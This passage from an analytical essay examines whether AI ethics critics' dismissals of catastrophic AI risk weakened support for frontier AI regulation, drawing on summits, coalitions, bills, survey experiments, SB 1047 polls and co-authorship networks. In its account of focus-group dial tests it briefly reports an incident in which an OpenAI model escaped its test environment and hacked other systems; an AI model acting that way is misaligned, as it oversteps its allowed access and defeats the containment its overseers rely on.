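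One of Vance's remarks was closer to the critics' views. He said that when a huge company asks for safety regulation, people should ask whether the rules will benefit the public or the company. Baker and Vallor had raised the same suspicion in 2023, and so had Andreessen in his argument about Baptists and bootleggers. Andreessen is the more likely influence, since Vance used to be a venture capitalist.

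The Paris declaration called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI and dealt with work, energy use and access for poorer countries, subjects the critics had been pressing. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity because it had neglected the risks of advanced AI. The campaigners had used the same phrase about Bletchley for nearly the opposite reason. The organisers used some of the critics' vocabulary but created none of the binding rules the critics wanted.

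The European Commission withdrew its AI Liability Directive that same week. Corporate Europe Observatory calls the directive an early casualty of the Commission's drive to cut regulation to improve competitiveness. The directive would have helped people claim compensation for harm caused by AI, roughly the "recourse" Bender had asked Congress for. Regulation of present harms thus lost ground in Europe that week too, although the distraction argument implies that it should have gained as governments lost interest in catastrophe.

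India, the next host, called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit and focused it on development and on spreading AI to countries that have little of it. That is a respectable aim, and its popularity in Delhi did not depend on American critics suggesting it.

### Alliances in 2026

The safety camp has spent the past year looking for allies, mostly on the right. The Daily Perspective's *Strange Bedfellows* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Verge, describes a secret conference that the Future of Life Institute held at a Marriott in New Orleans. About 90 political figures, church leaders and academics arrived without knowing who else was coming. The institute then backed a campaign called "Protect What's Human" with $8 million of advertising about family, work and national identity. The summary dates the conference to January 2025, but the campaign it led to dates from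 2026. Supporters of the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence range from Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, to Susan Rice, who advised President Obama.

The summary lists no AI ethics critic among the guests or signatories. It includes Bender, Gebru and Mitchell's old complaint that the institute's warnings draw attention away from present harm. So the alliance unites left and right much more clearly than it unites AI ethics and AI safety, and some ethicists would presumably find Bannon harder to work with than Bengio. Secrecy was also an odd choice for people who object to a few companies deciding the future in private.

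Another alliance formed in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker had signed. Pinker had dismissed fears of a doomsday computer, but he and Tegmark could now agree that a company which warns about self-improving AI should not be racing to build it. The fast.ai essay had made that point about the extinction statement's signatories in 2023. Accelerationists also signed, perhaps only because they dislike Anthropic for supporting regulation, so the signatories may want very different laws.

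Legislation is better evidence of what people will accept. Transformer reported that by early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. One is a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, who had signed on to the freeze in June. Another, the draft SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Bender had asked for that sort of clear accountability in 2023, though she wasn't thinking of a catastrophe.

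These drafts let each camp keep what it has won in the states. California can keep enforcing SB 53, and Colorado can keep a law on discrimination if its legislators still want one. But agreement among reformers has not yet produced a federal law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

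## What experiments, attention data and citation networks show

Letters and votes show what politicians and lobbyists did with the critics' arguments, but not whether hearing that AI catastrophe is hype makes people less willing to support a law to prevent it. An experiment could test this, although the largest one on this dispute tested the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now.

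### Extinction headlines and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans for Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to choose hypotheses to fit the results.

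Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups read five headlines each, along with the opening lines of the articles. One of these groups read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not sway the answers.

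Across the three studies, Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI and belief in falsehoods unrelated to AI. The main outcomes were ratings of how capable AI is of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on these ratings, in points on the scale. The p-value is the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested.

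| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | +0.28 on a 1–5 scale (p < 0.01) | Not reported | +0.25 on a 1–5 scale (p = 0.01); +0.31 on a 1–10 scale (p = 0.25) |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | +0.18 on a 1–5 scale (p < 0.01) | Not reported | +0.12 on a 1–5 scale (p = 0.22); +0.14 on a 1–10 scale (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 scale | Not measured | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
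| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 scale | Not measured | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Reading about extinction made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but not less capable of causing present harm. In Study 1, it made them think AI was more capable of present harm as well. Even after reading five headlines about the end of humanity, participants still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

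In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact (−0.42), as the distraction argument predicts. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, but narrowly missing the usual cut-off of 0.05 is not a good reason to ignore the result. A better reason for doubt is that it did not recur in Study 3. The Study 3 data are consistent with a true effect between roughly −0.2 and +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as the one in Study 2.

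Still, the two estimates differ by more than chance would usually explain. Study 3 was also not an exact repeat, since it had no British participants and people rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. A small distraction effect remains possible in some settings.

Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing alertness to present problems, which is about as much as the data support. Arvind Narayanan went further, writing publicly when the paper came out that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the argument had also failed for political coalitions, since the ethics and safety camps had often benefited from each other's efforts without wanting to work together. However, *Nature*'s editors and Bender had meant something broader than the opinions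 of survey participants. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

### What happens when people hear it is hype

Testing the charge against the critics would require the reverse experiment, measuring whether people who hear that AI catastrophe is hype become less willing to support limits on frontier AI. No group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read such a dismissal. The closest group read about immediate harms, but reading a headline about biased software is different from reading that fear of extinction is nonsense.

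Their article gives no coefficient for the effect of the immediate-harm headlines on fear of catastrophe, or for any group's support for AI policy, which they measured in Study 2. The data are public, so somebody could calculate both. A fall in either would show that present harms distract from catastrophe, but not that dismissing warnings about catastrophe reduces fear of it or support for policy.

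There is some evidence that reassurance can weaken support for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. People who read a positive account of AI's effect on the environment became more optimistic about it and less supportive of regulation. But that account promised a benefit, and a critic who calls AI a badly made product that exploits workers does not offer that kind of reassurance.

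Other researchers have tested warnings instead of dismissals. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a frightening article raised the share of readers who gave the risk the highest possible rating from 2 to 9 per cent, though a hopeful article increased support for regulation more. AI experts seem harder to persuade. Those who read safety texts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Dismissals seem unlikely to have large effects on people whom warnings barely affect, though nobody has tested this.

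### Polls that included the opponents' case

Two polls about SB 1047 came closer to the right question. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for action against catastrophic AI risk, commissioned both. In July 2024, 1,000 Californians polled for AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) read that the bill's opponents accused its supporters of "fear mongering" and expected the bill to drive companies away. Even so, 59 per cent supported the bill and 20 per cent opposed it. Asked to choose between the two sides' arguments, 57 per cent preferred the supporters' and 16 per cent the opponents'.

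Critics had complained about the wording of such polls, so in September AIPI wrote new questions with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the answers of 1,018 likely voters. This time the opponents' case included the argument that AI laws should focus on current harms. Voters preferred the supporters' arguments by 54 per cent to 28.

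Between the two polls, the opponents' share rose by 12 points while the supporters' fell by only 3, so most of the gain came from people who had been unsure. The current-harms argument could explain the shift, but so could any of several other changes between the polls. The new wording also included a warning that the bill might concentrate power in the AI industry and a statement that long-term risks were a matter for the national government. The September sample contained only likely voters, and the legislature had passed the bill in the meantime.

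The opponents did better still, at 33 per cent to 48, when AIPI and Ball named people and groups on each side. The named opponents included Nancy Pelosi and "numerous academic and civil society organizations". This mildly supports the idea that invoking other people's reputations helps more than using their arguments, although the question also included new arguments about start-ups and vague drafting.

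A poll's wording can produce almost any result on a subject few people have thought about. According to *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), a polling memo from August, likely voters were greatly concerned that laws such as SB 1047 might hold back innovation and hurt the state's economy, and they preferred federal rules to state ones by two to one. In an AIPI poll a few weeks later, 47 per cent of respondents wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, while 34 per cent wanted to leave the matter to the federal government.

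Hearing more arguments did not turn people against rules for present harms. For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation told 1,202 adults that some experts fear uncontrollable AI and that others call such concerns "exaggerated and an overreaction". The participants then weighed five arguments for and five against testing AI before anyone uses it to decide on loans, jobs or medical cover. Afterwards, 79 per cent favoured compulsory testing, as did 84 per cent of Republicans.

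This is roughly what the critics would hope for, since people read a dismissal of the long-term danger and still wanted a strong law on discrimination and error. But everyone read the same dismissal, so the result can't show whether support would otherwise have been 79 per cent or 85. The law in question was also closer to Bauer-Kahan's bill than to Wiener's.

Public opinion did not defeat SB 1047. In the poll that AIPI wrote with Ball, 62 per cent of voters supported the bill, and Newsom vetoed it about two weeks later. If dismissals of existential-risk warnings had reduced support by five points, 57 per cent would still have backed it.

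### Which warnings people respond to

If warnings of extinction never persuaded many people, critics who mocked those warnings had little influence to undo. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

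They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. This format keeps people from calling everything important, and their repeated choices can be combined into a ranking.

Jobs was the strongest theme, and children did nearly as well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly among older people and Trump voters. California's SB 1047 was mostly about weapons and cyberattacks, so its supporters did not have to rely on existential risk.

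The ranking is relative, so a message that loses to one about children may still persuade people who see it alone, and choosing a message doesn't mean supporting a bill. Each theme also had only three messages, so one unusual message, about an AI therapist who left the speaker doubting what was real, pulled down the average for mental health.

Trippenbach and colleagues are not neutral either. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI, and the others work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They take the risk of extinction seriously, and hope that rules prompted by worries about jobs and children will later help to prevent catastrophe. Their result is more credible because it goes against the message that first persuaded them, but they had already built a strategy around that result.

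They attribute the low score to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and ignore dangers they can't connect with their own lives, but concede that nobody has tested these explanations on AI. People had also heard extinction called science fiction for two years, which may have weakened the message before they tested it. A ranking from a single week can't distinguish between these explanations.

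More recent work suggests that support for regulation may not depend much on fear of catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious had conservative and liberal focus groups turn dials to record their reactions to scripts about AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in the first round people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies in the final script included government testing of AI systems, incident reports and a compulsory "kill switch". If the first-round finding holds more widely, a critic could persuade many people that catastrophe is hype without much reducing support for a frontier bill.

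The first script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. One would expect the opposite if the critics, whose readers are mostly on the left, had discredited executives' warnings as self-serving. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Listeners who had dismissed such dangers as fearmongering now thought them plausible.

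Engagious also tested a script for the other side, which promised longer lives, plentiful food and a patient tutor for every child, and it did badly. But the groups were small, Engagious had written the scripts to find a winning case for safety rules, and the opposing script did not quote a scholar calling the danger imaginary.

### Searches, news and money

Talk of extinction could also crowd out other subjects without changing anyone's opinion, because editors, foundations and committees have limited time. The data on this are weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because ChatGPT drew attention to every kind of AI risk at once.

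Google search data show little sign of crowding out. Interest in extinction by AI rose sharply in the spring of 2023 and then fell back, while searches for the best-known AI ethics researchers and institutes mostly held steady or increased afterward. In a simple model that adjusts for general interest in AI, most estimates of the effect of interest in extinction on other topics are indistinguishable from zero. For each standard deviation of interest in extinction, the estimated effect is −0.3 standard deviations on searches for copyright and +0.4 on searches for Emily Bender. The model assumes that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which can't be quite right.

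Funders also kept supporting work on AI's present harms. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Its grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, went from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. That year's statements about extinction risk are at least as likely to have increased this sum as to have reduced it.

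The search data also suggest that neither camp had captured the public's attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through two years of argument for and against warnings of catastrophe. They rose only in late August 2025, in response to press reports of a present harm, the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots.

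News coverage of AI became more alarmed after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), an analysis of the language of news articles, found that journalists more often wrote of "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying what these were. Such articles can't be counted for either side. When journalists do name a risk, they favour tangible social harms, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Misinformation, for example, ranked seventh among the risks in a large collection of research papers, but higher in the news.

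Even people who worry about extinction have shifted their attention towards more tangible risks. *From Paperclips to Bombs* documents this shift on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, after ChatGPT came out. Most contributors wrote about the full range of risks instead of splitting into factions.

All these figures bear on the distraction argument. To support the charge against the critics, someone would have to show that their attacks reduced interest in extinction risk. Interest did fall after the spring of 2023, when the attacks were fiercest, but interest in most news stories falls within weeks.

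### Who writes with whom

Opponents of regulation might find it easier to play AI ethics and AI safety researchers off against each other if the two groups rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two fields are. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove the irrelevant papers. That left 6,442 papers: 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics, and 609 with terms from both.

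Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written a paper together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. If the fields were the same size and people chose partners at random, the figure would be about 50 per cent. Chains of up to five collaborations connected 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random.

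The gap between ethics and safety research is real, but some of the other numbers are weaker evidence of it than they seem. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of fragility. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so it mostly reflects how a few prolific people connect the whole research area, and the divide adds only a little. Also, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network had used terms from both fields, so how wide the divide looks depends on how one treats them.

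Roytburg and Miller chose to study co-authorship rather than citations, and they warn that people who never write together may still read each other. Co-authorship has even less to do with political use, because a lobbyist or congressional aide can cite a scholar without any connection to her. A graph of conference papers would not show Lofgren and Eshoo's footnotes or the letters against preemption that both camps signed.

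Roytburg and Miller go beyond their data when they write that the divide extends into policy. They support this with two documents: an international report on AI safety that they think neglects bias, and a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics that leaves out catastrophe. They also cite "broad support for the 2023 research moratorium" as common ground, though Gebru and Bender attacked it within days.

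A more useful network would link lobbying documents to the works they cite. For each letter, hearing statement or advertisement, it would record the date, the author's position on the bill, and whether the author also opposed rules on present harms. Researchers could then compare how often opponents who favor deregulation cite ethics critics, economists, court cases and their own commissioned research. The dozen or so documents from the SB 1047 fight are a start, but they are too few for statistical analysis.

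### The missing experiment

The experiment that would test the charge is not complicated. Researchers would assign people at random to four groups and show them different texts:

- a critic's dismissal of AI catastrophe;
- an industry dismissal of it;
- both dismissals;
- neither.

Everyone would then read the same neutral summary of a frontier AI bill, covering its safety tests, shutdown requirement and penalties, and say whether they supported the bill.

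The most informative comparison is between people who read both dismissals and people who read only the industry's. Companies will argue against a frontier bill whatever the critics do, so the difference in support between these groups shows what a lobbyist gains by adding a critic. The group that read only the critic shows how her writing affects support when no lobbyist is involved.

Suppose that 60 per cent of people would support the bill without a dismissal and 55 per cent would with one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group needs

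*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530

people, or about 6,120 for all four groups. That is more than in any one of Hoes and Gilardi's studies but well below their total. With the 1,200 or so per group that they had in Study 3, the smallest fall they could have detected as reliably is about 5.6 points.

An experiment needs a larger sample to test whether the critic's dismissal does more damage when combined with the industry's than it does alone. The test compares two differences, and detecting a five-point gap between them requires about 3,060 people per group.

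In the experiment, half the people who see the critic's text should also see the rules she asked for. Bender's two paragraphs on fantasy may lower support for a frontier bill when a lobbyist quotes them alone, but have no effect or raise it when the demand for accountability follows. The researchers should also ask about a bill on discrimination by automated decisions, to find out whether people whose support for frontier limits drops want more regulation of present harms or just less regulation.

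To separate a critic's reputation from her argument, an experiment would have to attribute the same sentence to a professor for some readers and to a company for others. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, varied the source in this way, giving 635 Chinese adults information about AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. The experiment measured trust and credibility, not support for a law. It also used two versions of the risk for each source, which left only about 53 people per combination, far too few to detect a five-point shift.

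Even a perfect version of the experiment would measure public opinion, but the charge is mostly about legislators. California has 120 legislators and one governor, too few to fill groups of 1,530. Researchers could run a smaller experiment on legislative staff, who read the letters and write the briefings, but it would detect only large effects.
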